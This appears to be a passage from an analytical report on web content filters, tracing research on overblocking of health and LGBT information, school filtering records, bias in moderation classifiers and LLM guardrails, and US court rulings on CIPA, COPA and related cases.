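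In his declaration in *Bradburn*, Resnick objected that patrons don't visit domains at random. Haselton's sample contained neither google.com nor yahoo.com, which patrons would almost certainly use. Resnick expected FortiGuard to make fewer errors on popular sites, because its maker would put more effort into classifying them, and he reported that his own study confirmed this. Stark's results support his expectation for misses but not for wrong blocks. SafeEyes, for example, blocked 3.2% of clean pages from MSN's index and 16.5% of clean results from popular searches. One possible reason is that more than a third of the popular searches returned something explicit, and the clean results from those searches may have resembled the explicit ones.

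Resnick also objected that Haselton had rated the sites by loosely defined criteria and that nobody had checked the ratings. Resnick's own team used stricter methods, but its ratings were still not perfectly reliable. In April 2012 the court ruled for the library without mentioning either study. It accepted that the filter blocked even adults from some material that the US Constitution protects.

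Resnick was right that a random sample of domains doesn't show how often a filter wrongly blocks a typical patron. But a sample weighted toward popular sites gives little information about the risk that an obscure site will be wrongly blocked. That risk matters to the site's owner, who may not know about the block.

Rowe and King (2015), in *An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters*, used data from a project that lets people in Britain check whether filters block their websites. The project requested a large collection of web addresses through connections from the main home and mobile internet providers, each with its filter on the default setting. Rowe and King compared the results with each provider's description of what it blocked. They found that overblocking ranged from 2% (EE) to 6% (BT), and underblocking from 30% (O2) to 82% (TalkTalk).

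Comparisons between providers need care because their policies covered different content. EE's policy was to block sex advice, so blocking a sex-advice site would count as correct for EE but as an error for a provider without that category. A provider could therefore have a low rate of overblocking because it defined what to block broadly. BT's 6% is also not directly comparable with the 6% that Finnell found for Cyber Patrol at Tacoma, because Rowe and King describe theirs as a share of the addresses they tested, while Finnell's is a share of the sites that the filter blocked. If a filter blocks 12% of the addresses in a test and half of those blocks are wrong, its error rate is 6% by the first measure and 50% by the second.

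## Why are health and LGBT information blocked by mistake?

EE's filter blocked a sex-advice site in line with EE's policy. Likewise, filters block a lot of other health information because someone has turned on a category that includes it. Classifiers also make mistakes, a disproportionate number of them on pages about sexual health and about lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) people.

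### The price of a stricter setting

Caroline Richardson, of the University of Michigan Medical School, and Paul Resnick, who later reviewed the evidence in *Bradburn*, measured how much filters block health information at different settings. They did the study for the Kaiser Family Foundation (KFF), a US health research organization, and the Journal of the American Medical Association published the results in December 2002.

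The researchers collected 3,053 health sites and 516 pornographic ones, according to *See No Evil*, The Communication Initiative's summary of the study. They found the health sites by searching for 24 health topics on six search engines with no filter running. They then tested six filters on these sites at three levels of strictness. The least restrictive level blocked only pornography. The intermediate level copied one statewide school network and added subjects such as nudity, drugs and hate material. The most restrictive level added any category that a school or library might plausibly block, including tobacco, swimsuits and dating. Unlike the slider described earlier, which only moved a threshold, each stricter level added categories.

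The choice of restrictiveness level mattered more than the choice of filtering product. On average, the filters blocked 1.4% of health sites at the least restrictive level, 5% at the intermediate level and 24% at the most restrictive. The share of pornographic sites they blocked rose only from 87% at the lowest level to 91% at the highest, according to PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002). Among the sites in the study, the highest level blocked about 690 more health sites and about 21 more pornographic sites than the lowest.

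Blocking rates varied widely by topic. Even at the least restrictive level, filters blocked about one in ten of the health sites found by searching for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay", seven times the average. At the intermediate level they blocked between 20% and 27%, depending on the search term. The Advocate (2002), an LGBT magazine, reported that the strictest level blocked about half of all sexual-health sites. The blocked pages included one on sexually transmitted diseases from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and one on birth control from the Food and Drug Administration.

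The filters often disagreed about which pages to block. At the least restrictive level, each of the six blocked about 10% of safe-sex sites on average, but 33% of the sites were blocked by at least one filter. That combined figure would have been about 10% if all six had blocked the same sites, and about 47% (1 − 0.9^6) if their errors had been unrelated. Since it lies between the two, many of these blocks came from peculiarities of individual companies' lists. A page that most filters allowed can't have looked much like pornography.

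Richardson and Resnick found their pornographic sites through search engines, so the 87% is closer to Stark's results for searches than to his lower results for random pages. They also counted every block on a health site, even if the chosen categories covered it, so a guide to quitting smoking blocked under "tobacco" would be part of the 24%. The software was the same at every level, so most of the increase from 1.4% to 24% probably came from the added categories and not from worse sorting.

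KFF's *See No Evil* (2002) concludes that filters can block pornography without blocking much health information, as long as they aren't set to the strictest level. N2H2, whose filter the courts had examined, called the study a victory for filtering, according to InternetNews' *Study*. That was a fair reading of the results for the least restrictive level, but California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds* reports that only one of the 20 school districts and library systems the researchers surveyed used that level.

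### Words in common with pornography

A page that explains how to put on a condom mentions many of the same body parts and acts as a pornographic page. Pornographic sites also sort their videos using words that people use for themselves, such as "gay" and "lesbian". A classifier that relies heavily on vocabulary will therefore give high scores to health and LGBT pages as well as pornographic ones.

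Early filters relied almost entirely on keywords. Companies could review only a fraction of the web, so they used words and phrases such as "over 18", "breast" and "sex", according to the National Coalition Against Censorship (NCAC), which campaigns against such blocking. These filters blocked a great deal of material on sexuality, feminism and gay and lesbian issues.

Some filters still make crude word-matching errors. In September 2026, the school district in Richardson, Texas, explained that its filter had blocked a student's search for "Trump" because it detected "rum", as WBAP's *SBOE Member* (2026) reported. That error is easy to recognize, and matching only whole words would fix it. Errors that confuse sexual health information with pornography are harder to fix because both use the same words, so the filter has to distinguish pages by their purpose.

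### Categories that file identity under sex

Some filters put LGBT pages in a sexual category because the category is defined to include them. Securly, whose filter more than 20,000 schools use, defines its "sexual content" category as websites about sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy that do not contain pornography. ContentKeeper, another school filter, has a "human sexuality" category that includes support groups, information and entertainment news for LGBT people. *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024), an investigation by the nonprofit news organization The Markup, describes both categories.

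A school administrator who sees "sexual content" in a list of categories would reasonably expect it to include pornography. N2H2's "Sex" category was misleading in the same way twenty years earlier. A more accurate classifier would block more suicide-prevention sites for gay teenagers, because those sites fall within the category as it is defined.

Securly's vice president of marketing, Joshua Mukai, told The Markup that the category helps schools avoid overblocking by letting them allow sites that discuss sexual topics for students of a suitable age. He has a point, because schools could not allow these sites and still block pornography if Securly put both in one category. But the separate category helps a school only if whoever configures the filter reads the definition. That benefit is also no reason to put an advocacy group in the same category as advice on contraception. Two other companies,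 iboss and Lightspeed, removed similar categories after the ACLU began a campaign against them in 2011.

It can be just as easy to block health information on purpose. Blocksi, another school filter, sorts the web into 79 categories, including "abortion" and "sex education", according to the Woodhull Foundation, which campaigns for sexual freedom. An administrator who blocks "sex education" can tell from the name what the category covers.

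### What the training labels teach

EFF noted in its work on school filters that reviewers at filter companies sometimes categorized pages by common sense, whether or not the pages fit the written definition. A classifier trained on such labels learns the reviewers' habits as well as the definition.

The choice of training examples can cause mistakes even when every label is correct. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in HateXplain, a public collection of posts, annotators had labelled as hateful 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups. A classifier that learned from such a collection and paid attention only to a group's name would give every sentence containing that name a score of about 0.85. If it flagged all of them on a forum where only 2% were hateful, 98% of those flags would be wrong. One prolific author can also distort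 a collection. The paper cites a finding that a single person wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in one well-known dataset, and a single person wrote 90% of the racist ones.

Researchers tested five commercial services that websites use to screen comments, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. Between March and August 2024 they sent about five million queries, using HateXplain and three other labelled collections. On HateXplain, the services flagged between 41% and 77% of the acceptable sentences. When the researchers changed only the group named in a sentence, from a majority to a minority, scores usually rose, especially for LGBT terms. This happened with every service. The word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to put an innocent sentence above many thresholds.

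Relying on particular words also makes classifiers miss hateful speech, because much of it contains neither slurs nor the name of the group it attacks. On ToxiGen, a dataset built largely from such indirect examples, the services missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful sentences. An LGBT user of a forum that relies on one of these services could therefore have a harmless post about being gay blocked and still have to read veiled insults.

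These error rates depend on the collections, in which half of the examples were hateful, and on labels that were sometimes doubtful. When two of the researchers reread a sample of the supposed false positives, they judged that between 2% and 13% were hateful, depending on the service. The word-replacement test is less affected by these two problems, because it compares a sentence with a near copy of itself and doesn't depend on labels. The companies may also have changed their models since 2024. They don't reveal what they trained on, so the 85% figure shows how such a bias could arise but doesn't prove that it arose that way in their models.

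### Blocking a site to block a subject

A filter can also block an article without analyzing its content, by blocking the whole site. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* reports that Aleeza Siddique, a 15-year-old in Northern California, could not open an article about LGBTQ+ rights in the online magazine Slate because her school's filter blocked all of Slate. In her Spanish class, every link the teacher had chosen to the broadcaster Telemundo led to a picture of a padlock.

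Slate is a news magazine, so sexual vocabulary did not cause this error, which affected its articles on every subject. The error still matters here because general news sites publish a lot of health and LGBT information.

### What the school records show

The Markup's reporters asked 26 school districts for records of what their filters had blocked, and 16 districts in 11 states supplied some. According to The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools*, the reporters started with the 15 districts that had banned the most books in the 2022–23 school year, then added eight that used the same filter as one of those, two where they had interviewed students, and one as a trial. Because the reporters did not choose districts at random, the records can't show how common any practice is across the country, but they are good evidence of what districts can do with a filter.

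The 16 districts' filters logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month. Many of these were advertisements or images within a page, which a student might never notice. Thirteen districts gave the categories of the blocked material. Pornography and nudity were not among the ten most-blocked categories in any of them, and games, social media and advertisements appeared far more often. Students may rarely try to open pornography on a school network, so this doesn't show that the pornography filter was useless.

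Eight of the 13 districts had blocked sites that their filters labelled "sex education" or "abortion", and nine had blocked sites under a health label. These counts include blocks on visitors. Officials in Rockwood, Missouri, and Manatee County, Florida, explained that their filters blocked sites such as cdc.gov only for guests, who get stricter settings. The records do not show which type of user made a request. This may be why The Markup reported in its main article that only a handful of districts blocked sex-education sites.

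Some of the blocks look like software errors. Forsyth County, Georgia, blocks relatively few categories, yet its filter stopped a video analysis of Picasso's painting *Guernica*, a physics lesson and children's songs about the days of the week. Administrators are unlikely to have wanted to block these.

LGBT sites were blocked in Rockwood for a different reason. The district uses the filter ContentKeeper and has chosen to block its "human sexuality" category. Almost 50 sites appeared in the district's records under that label, including dating sites, news and advocacy groups, and none of them hosted pornographic images. The filter was sorting sites as its maker had defined the category. After individual requests, Rockwood allowed high-school students to visit the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBT young people. The district may not have known at first that the category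 would block a suicide-prevention site, but after considering the site, it chose to keep the block for younger students.

Bob Deneau, Rockwood's chief information officer, said the test for unblocking a category was "Is there educational purpose?" Under that rule, a site stays blocked until someone makes a case for it. Meanwhile, Rockwood's students could read material from Focus on the Family and the Alliance Defending Freedom, two Christian organizations that oppose LGBT causes. ContentKeeper presumably puts those organizations in another category, so a district that blocks "human sexuality" blocks one side of an argument but not the other. The ACLU had already won a case over this pattern against Camdenton, another Missouri district.

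Other districts made different choices with similar tools, and no change to the classifier would have affected the outcomes. Seattle's schools use Securly and leave its "sexual content" category unblocked. In Katy, Texas, a student, Cameron Samuels, filed a grievance about ContentKeeper's "human sexuality" category. Administrators rejected it, but the school board overruled them and unblocked the whole category for high-school students. When a parent, Anne Russey, later asked for the Trevor Project to be available in elementary schools, the board refused.

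### Why the cost stays out of sight

Filter companies still treat their lists as proprietary, so school districts choose categories by name without seeing which sites they cover. The affected students know more about what is blocked, but few of them can do anything about it. Ten of the 16 districts gave students no way to appeal a block, and another three let them ask only through a teacher.

Scott Hansen, Manatee's chief technology officer, told The Markup that today's most popular filters categorize the web well and that few teachers ask him to unblock a site. Filters have probably improved since the tests of 2002, but the number of requests is poor evidence of that, as it was in Westerville's library. Students told The Markup they got around blocks by looking things up on their phones.

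Mistaken blocks do more harm to students without a phone or a home connection. Richardson told the Associated Press (2002) that the groups with the least internet access at home also face the greatest risk of some of the illnesses they might look up.

The law adds to the imbalance. Under CIPA, the Federal Communications Commission can refuse internet subsidies to a district that fails to block pornography, but there is no penalty for blocking too much. An administrator who unblocks a category takes a small risk of a scandal or a lost subsidy, but leaving it blocked leads, at worst, to a support ticket. In the threshold formula, the administrator's cost for a wrong block is therefore close to zero, however much the block harms the student.

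### What teachers, students and parents report

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights nonprofit, asked 1,006 teachers, 1,316 high-school students and 1,028 parents about these filters in the summer of 2024 (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025, *Out of Step*). Of the teachers, 97% worked at a school with a filter. Among those who knew of a filter at their school, 71% of teachers and 68% of students said that in the past year it had blocked something students needed for an assignment.

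The wording of the survey questions, given in the slides for CDT's *Out of Step* (2025), affects how to read the results on LGBT content. When asked what their school blocks, 28% of teachers selected LGBTQ+ content, though some may be wrong about the settings. A separate question asked students and teachers whether they agreed with a statement that began "I feel like content that's associated with…" and went on to say that such content is more likely to be blocked. About half of students agreed for sexual orientation (51%), reproductive health (48%) and transgender or other gender-expansive students (48%). Teachers agreed less often, at 42%, 46% and 36% respectively. The Markup's article on the survey reported that about half of respondents said schools block information on sexual orientation and reproductive health, which is a stronger claim than the respondents made.

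In the same survey, 17% of students and 32% of parents thought schools should block LGBTQ+ content. Laird and colleagues write that schools block such content more than either group considers appropriate, but the 28% of teachers who reported such blocking is a smaller share than the 32% of parents who wanted it. The two percentages also measure different things, since the teachers were reporting a practice, not giving an opinion on it. A school that blocks these pages may be following one family's wishes and going against another's. Only 15% of parents recalled being asked what their child's school should block.

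None of these answers shows whether a block came from a software error or a deliberate setting, because a student who loses access to a page for an assignment usually doesn't see the reason.

### The same pattern in AI training data and guardrails

Developers of language models also run classifiers over web text before training and delete what the classifiers flag. A wrongly deleted page produces no block message, and the model has less text on that subject to learn from.

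In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four training-data filters and three guardrail models on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two of the filters are word lists. Shutterstock lists sexual terms, and Hatebase lists slurs. The other two, Dolma and HateBERT, are classifiers trained to detect toxic or abusive language. The guardrail models were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came out of academic research. The researchers picked out sentences that mentioned people of different genders and counted how often each system flagged them.

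| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock (word list) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |
| Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Hatebase (word list) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

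The first four systems flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all seven systems over-flag marginalized groups, but in their table the other three flagged mentions of transgender people no more often than mentions of cisgender people.

The four probably have sexual vocabulary in common. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed moderately with the Shutterstock word list, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Llama-Guard agreed with the list less, at 0.25. The guardrails are language models with eight billion parameters and should be able to tell a sex-education page from an advertisement for escorts, yet many of their decisions match those of a list that ignores context. This doesn't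 prove that the models react to single words, because sentences with sexual words often have sexual content.

For the same reason, a higher flag rate does not necessarily mean a higher error rate. Pornographic sites and escort advertisements often use transgender terms, and if more of the transgender mentions in the sample came from such pages, an accurate classifier would flag more of them too. The researchers compared groups of different sentences, whereas Hartmann and colleagues held the rest of the text constant. It seems very likely that the sample explains why the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%. Rates that close to 100% suggest that many of those sentences came from similar pages, perhaps advertisements.

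The make-up of the sample is also unclear. According to the paper, the rates for identity groups come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for each group should add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to only about 77%. Either some of the sentences came from outside that set, or the researchers applied the filters differently at the two stages. In both cases, the sample has a much higher share of flagged material than ordinary web text. In ordinary web text, Llama-Guard would certainly not flag 38% of sentences about transgender people, and the ratios between groups might also differ.

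To find out whether the flags were justified, two linguistics students judged 500 sentences, considering the harm of keeping each one and the harm of deleting it. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One of the sentences they would have kept was about how clinicians scrape a wart to examine it. Dolma flagged it, and Qwen3Guard marked it as controversial, under "unethical acts". One student objected that deleting it would take health information away from people with warts.

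The 91.3% does not mean that nine out of ten guardrail alarms are false, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, where at least one system is likely to be wrong. The two students also disagreed with each other on 15% of their judgments. A guardrail checks whether a sentence fits its maker's list of unsafe content, while the students judged whether a training collection would be better without it. Some of the 91.3% therefore comes from this difference in criteria rather than from guardrails misapplying their own lists.

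The result still suggests that developers who reuse a guardrail or a word list to clean their training data may delete much that a human reader would keep. If the deployed model has a similar guardrail, the same bias will also affect users who ask about the subject.

### When does a strict setting make sense?

Some people who set filters have good reasons to be strict. An elementary school may want to block pornography, games, dating sites and tobacco advertising, and the Kaiser figures do not measure the benefits of doing so. Seven-year-olds seldom look up condoms, so they lose little when a filter blocks the results. Filters also still miss some of what they are meant to block. Tutor (2025), in *Parents’ Survey*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that they often fail to block obscene content. She accepts that they can block too much about medical treatment, drugs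 and relationships.

Given the Kaiser results, the strictest level is hard to justify for someone who mainly wants to block pornography. Compared with the least restrictive level, it blocked four more of every hundred pornographic sites and about 23 more of every hundred health sites. In the researchers' own collection of sites, that meant about 33 more health sites blocked for each additional pornographic site blocked. The strictest level would be the better choice only for someone who thinks missing one pornographic site is more than 33 times as bad as wrongly blocking one health site.

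The exchange rate between misses and wrong blocks depends on which sites people come across. The parent in the earlier example thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block. If the child came across equal numbers of pornographic and health sites, the break-even ratio would be about 5.7, so the strictest level would be worth it. It would stop being worth it if the child came across more than about 1.6 health sites for every pornographic one. A teenager looking for health information will be far above that number, since Richardson and Resnick found that such searches seldom led to pornography by accident.

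Fear of losing a subsidy doesn't justify the strictest level either. CIPA is about obscene or harmful images, and the strictest level blocks hardly more of them than the least restrictive one. A district also doesn't have to choose between the two extremes, because most school filters let it block games and dating without blocking sex education. Richardson and Resnick did not test such combinations, so it is unknown how many health pages they would block. Seattle uses a similar combination, blocking games and social media but not the category for sexual health and LGBT advocacy, although its records still show some blocked sites under a health label.

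## What have courts said about laws that require filters?

CIPA, the law behind many of the school and library filters described so far, makes filtering a condition of two federal subsidies. One, called E-rate, provides discounts on internet access. It was worth $58.5 million to libraries in the year to June 2002, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). The other provides grants for library technology, for which Congress appropriated more than $149 million in fiscal year 2002. A library that takes neither subsidy can leave its internet access unfiltered.

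### What CIPA requires

A library that takes either subsidy must run software to block obscene images and child pornography for everyone, and images that are "harmful to minors" for minors. Legally, obscenity is much narrower than pornography. "Harmful to minors" roughly means sexual images that would be obscene if judged with a child in mind. Schools that take E-rate discounts have similar duties. The law covers only images, so it doesn't apply to text, however explicit.

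A library that gets a discount on even one computer's connection must filter all its computers with internet access, including those it bought with its own money and those only staff use. Staff may turn the filter off for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes". Under E-rate they may do this only for adults, but the grant program allows it for anyone.

Becker found that no filter company had a category that matched the law's definitions, and obscenity depends partly on local community standards. A library therefore had to block a broader category, such as pornography, so some mismatches were unavoidable.

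### Why the trial court struck down the library rules

Libraries, patrons and website publishers sued, and a panel of three federal judges heard 20 witnesses over eight days. Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives, but may not use them to induce recipients to violate the US Constitution. The judges therefore had to decide whether a library that installed a filter would violate its patrons' right to free speech, which includes a right to receive information.

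The answer depended on how strictly the judges examined the library's decision. Under rational-basis review, the most lenient test, the decision only has to be reasonable. Under strict scrutiny, it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. The government argued for rational-basis review. It saw filtering the web as the same kind of choice as buying books on gardening instead of golf, which a library with a limited budget may do.

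The panel disagreed. According to Becker, a library that offers internet access lets speakers from around the world reach its patrons on almost any subject, which makes the service more like a public park than a bookshelf. Courts apply strict scrutiny when a government body excludes some speech from such a place because of its content.

The filters failed that test because of their errors. The panel found that, with 2002 technology, nobody could build a filter that avoided both substantial overblocking and substantial underblocking. It also found that libraries had less restrictive ways to deal with pornography. They could penalize patrons who looked at illegal material, require a parent's consent or presence for unfiltered use by minors, place unfiltered screens out of other people's sight, or make filtering optional.

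The government pointed out that librarians could turn the filter off, but the judges did not think this solved the problem. Some patrons would be too embarrassed to ask, unblocking a site could take days, and small branches might not have the staff to do it. One teenager had testified that a public library was the only place where she could find information important to her about her sexuality. In May 2002 the panel struck down CIPA's library provisions.

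### Why the Supreme Court reversed

The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2003 by six votes to three, but no opinion had majority support. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, reasoned that libraries provide internet access, as they do books, to give patrons material of suitable quality. He noted that libraries have always selected material by its content and that most do not stock pornography. Since librarians cannot review every page on the web, he considered it reasonable for them to exclude entire categories.

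Rehnquist also criticized the alternatives to filters. He argued that watching patrons' screens would be more intrusive than a filter and would turn librarians into compliance officers whom patrons might avoid. He also argued that privacy screens and hidden monitors would make it easier for patrons to look at pornography.

Rehnquist accepted that filters wrongly block harmless pages, but thought a promise from the government removed any constitutional problem. At the hearing in March 2003, Solicitor General Theodore Olson had told the justices that a librarian could unblock a site or turn off the whole filter when a patron asked, and that the patron would not have to explain why. Rehnquist wrote that patrons might find asking embarrassing, but that the Constitution does not guarantee access to information without embarrassment.

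The other two votes came from Justices Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer, who relied on the same promise. Kennedy wrote that if librarians would turn off the filter for adults without significant delay, "there is little to this case". Breyer applied a stricter test than Rehnquist, asking whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the law's benefits. He thought it was not, because asking a librarian was no more of a burden than requesting a book from closed stacks or another library.

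The plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law as a whole rather than its application in a particular case. Kennedy and Breyer left open the possibility that a patron could sue a library that made unblocking difficult. The law needed at least one of their votes to survive, so the outcome depended on an assurance about how thousands of local libraries would behave.

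Justice David Souter, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, did not believe the assurance that adults could get an unfiltered computer just by asking. He would not have dissented if they could. CIPA says that a library "may" turn off the filter, not that it must. The words "bona fide research or other lawful purposes" suggest that staff can ask for a reason, and the Federal Communications Commission had declined to tell libraries when they should agree to a request. Souter also rejected the comparison with choosing books, because a library that filters the web has already paid for access to all of it. He likened filtering to buying an encyclopedia and cutting out pages.

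Justice John Paul Stevens thought that even a reliable promise to unblock pages on request would not be enough, because patrons usually can't tell what a blocked page contains and so don't know whether it is worth asking for. He compared the filtering requirement to a law making libraries keep much of their collection in unmarked, locked rooms. He objected to Congress imposing filters on the 93% of public libraries that had not chosen to filter all their computers by 2000, but he had no objection to a library making that choice itself.

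The justices disagreed mainly about adults. Souter would have upheld the law if only children's interests had been at stake, and he did not think a child's awkwardness about asking for an unfiltered computer affected the law's constitutionality. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore gave little protection to children, for whom filters are most often set. In a library with E-rate discounts, a sixteen-year-old who can't open a page about contraception can ask the staff to unblock it, but the law doesn't let the staff turn off the filter for a minor.

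### A library that refused to turn off its filter

The *Bradburn* case in Washington State, in which experts had argued over how to sample websites, tested whether Olson's promise held in practice. The North Central Regional Library District would not turn off its filter for adults who asked. Adults could only ask staff to unblock a particular site, and staff then decided whether the library's policy allowed it.

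The federal judge first asked the Washington Supreme Court whether this policy violated the state constitution. In 2010 that court ruled six to three for the library, treating filtering as a decision about what belonged in the library's collection. In 2012 the federal judge ruled that the policy did not violate the US Constitution either. He considered it reasonable for a system of mostly small branches that children also used.

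This was the kind of case that Kennedy and Breyer had left open, and the library won it. CIPA allowed librarians to do what Olson had described but did not require it. The *Bradburn* rulings do not bind courts in other states, but they show that a library can win in court without keeping the promise that the 2003 decision depended on.

### A category that sorted sites by viewpoint

A school district lost a case in the same year, although it had a procedure for unblocking sites and granted most requests. In *Parents, Families, and Friends of Lesbians and Gays v. Camdenton School District* (2012), Judge Nanette Laughrey of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri considered a filter that the district had built around a free product called URL Blacklist. The plaintiffs were four organizations with websites supporting LGBT young people, including PFLAG, and a student who sued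 under the name Jane Doe.

URL Blacklist sorted websites into lists by subject, and administrators could turn each list on or off. Camdenton had turned on the lists for advertisements, pornography, "mixed adult" and "sexuality". URL Blacklist's pseudonymous compiler had taken many of the sites from DMOZ, a web directory in which volunteers collected good sources of information on each subject. DMOZ kept "sexuality" separate from "gay, lesbian, and bisexual", which had subsections on history, law, politics and religion. URL Blacklist merged the two into its own "sexuality" list, which included more than 99% of the sites in each category.

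PFLAG identified 41 sites on the "sexuality" list that expressed a positive view of LGBT people. It tested the sites on five other filters designed to help schools comply with CIPA, and none blocked any of the 41. URL Blacklist generally put sites with a negative view of LGBT people in its "religion" category, which Camdenton left open, so students could read them. But it put the site of Evangelicals Concerned, a religious group with a supportive view, on the "sexuality" list, which Camdenton blocked.

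The filter was also bad at blocking pornography. David Hinkle, who developed a competing product called CIPAFilter, tested both on 500 sexually explicit websites. URL Blacklist missed about 30% of them, while CIPAFilter missed 3.2%. By CIPAFilter's standards, CIPA required schools to block only 2.4% of the sites on the "sexuality" list.

Hinkle's figures call for some caution because he was testing his own product against a competitor's. Laughrey's order also describes the 30% as the share missed by the "sexuality" list, but Camdenton had turned on a pornography list too, so its whole system may have missed a smaller share. The finding about viewpoint rests on how URL Blacklist categorized sites, not on these figures.

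Laughrey also found that the district intended to discriminate. The ACLU had sent two letters explaining what the list did. After the second, the district unblocked the four sites the letters named, but the superintendent, Timothy Hadfield, testified that he did nothing more to make sure students could reach other supportive sites. A school board member had expressed concern about students visiting "websites saying it's okay to be gay". Camdenton's only stated purpose was to comply with CIPA, and other filters did that better, so Laughrey inferred that the district had another reason for keeping this one.

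The district defended itself by pointing to its unblocking procedure. Students could send a request from the page that told them a site was blocked, and staff replied within 24 hours. In five or six years the district had received about 2,000 requests and granted around 80% of them. This seemed better than many of the systems described earlier, which gave students no way to appeal. But in about 1,600 cases, staff who looked at a blocked site decided that students should be able to see it.

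Laughrey rejected the defence for several reasons. The form told students to enter a username based on their real name, and the district could probably trace requests to the students who made them. Doe was afraid that a request would draw attention to her and lead to more taunting. Even a truly anonymous procedure would have made students looking for one viewpoint wait up to a day, and would have suggested to them that the school considered that viewpoint less worthy. A librarian testified that students "can't know what sites are unavailable if they're blocked", and Stevens had made much the same point about library patrons.

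The district argued that the 2003 library decision had settled the matter. Laughrey answered that the library case was about excluding a subject, pornography, and that nobody in that case had claimed the filters favoured one side of a debate. Courts apply a much stricter test when a government body suppresses a viewpoint, and a request form does not fix the problem.

Laughrey wrote that if Camdenton had blocked everything about LGBT issues, supportive or hostile, she would have applied the more lenient standard from the library case. A district might therefore strengthen its legal position by giving its students access to less information.

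On February 15, 2012, Laughrey granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It gave Camdenton 30 days to stop using the system as then configured, and barred any new system from discriminating against sites with a positive view of LGBT people. The district could comply by allowing all the acceptable sites from DMOZ's gay, lesbian and bisexual category, or by buying another filter, such as CIPAFilter, which about a thousand school districts had bought. The order came from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri and bound only Camdenton. A decade later, the Rockwood district, also in Missouri, was using ContentKeeper's "human sexuality" category with a similar effect.

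### When parents choose the filter

Courts viewed filters much more favorably when the government was defending COPA, a law against commercial websites that let minors see sexual material. A company that broke the law faced a fine of $50,000, and its staff faced up to six months in prison. They could defend themselves by showing that they had checked visitors' ages, for example by requiring a credit card. The challengers argued that parents could protect their children with filters instead.

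In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that COPA should stay on hold until a trial. Kennedy, writing for the majority, called filters less restrictive because they limit what a particular household receives and leave everyone else free to publish and read. Adults without children don't need a filter, and parents can turn theirs off for their own reading. Filters might also work better than COPA. One witness estimated that 40% of the material harmful to minors came from outside the United States, where COPA would have had little effect.

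The trial court noted in 1999 that it had received no evidence of how often filters blocked too much or too little. A commission set up by Congress had rated the effectiveness of filters at 7.4 when they ran on a network server and 6.5 when they ran on home computers, compared with 5.9 for adult identification services and 5.5 for credit card checks, but these ratings were not error rates. Kennedy accepted that filters were imperfect, but the government had to prove that they were less effective than its law, so the lack of evidence counted against the government.

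The challengers in the library case lost despite presenting thousands of wrongly blocked pages, while those in *Ashcroft* won without any measured error rates. The main difference was which side had to prove its case. A law that punishes people for what they publish must pass strict scrutiny, whereas Rehnquist asked only whether a library's decision to filter was reasonable.

The justices also judged the same errors differently depending on who imposed the filter. Stevens, Souter and Ginsburg, who had dissented in the library case, joined Kennedy's opinion in 2004. Breyer, who had found the overblocking in libraries tolerable, now dissented and cited overblocking as one reason filters were a poor substitute for COPA. These positions may be consistent, since a tool can be accurate enough for a parent to choose but too inaccurate for Congress to require.

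After the trial in 2006, Reed struck down COPA. He had much better evidence than the Supreme Court, including Stark's and Mewett's tests, and he decided that underblocking was the more important error. A parent can unblock a site that a filter wrongly blocked but cannot undo a child's exposure to pornography. An appeals court upheld his ruling in 2008, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2009.

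In terms of the threshold formula, Reed gave a wrong block little weight because the parent who set the filter could reverse it. That reasoning holds only if the parent hears about the error. The 2002 panel's point about embarrassment applies even more strongly to a teenager who would have to ask a parent to unblock a page about being gay or having an abortion.

### What *Paxton* did to the argument for filters

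After COPA, the availability of filters became the standard argument against laws that require age checks for pornography. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* notes that, at the time of *Ashcroft*, age checks did not appear to be the least restrictive way to protect minors. The argument became much weaker in June 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*.

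The case was about a 2023 Texas law that requires commercial websites to check that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. Sites must check age using official identification or records of, for example, a job or mortgage. At least 21 other states had similar laws by the time of the ruling. A trial judge had blocked the Texas law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filters instead.

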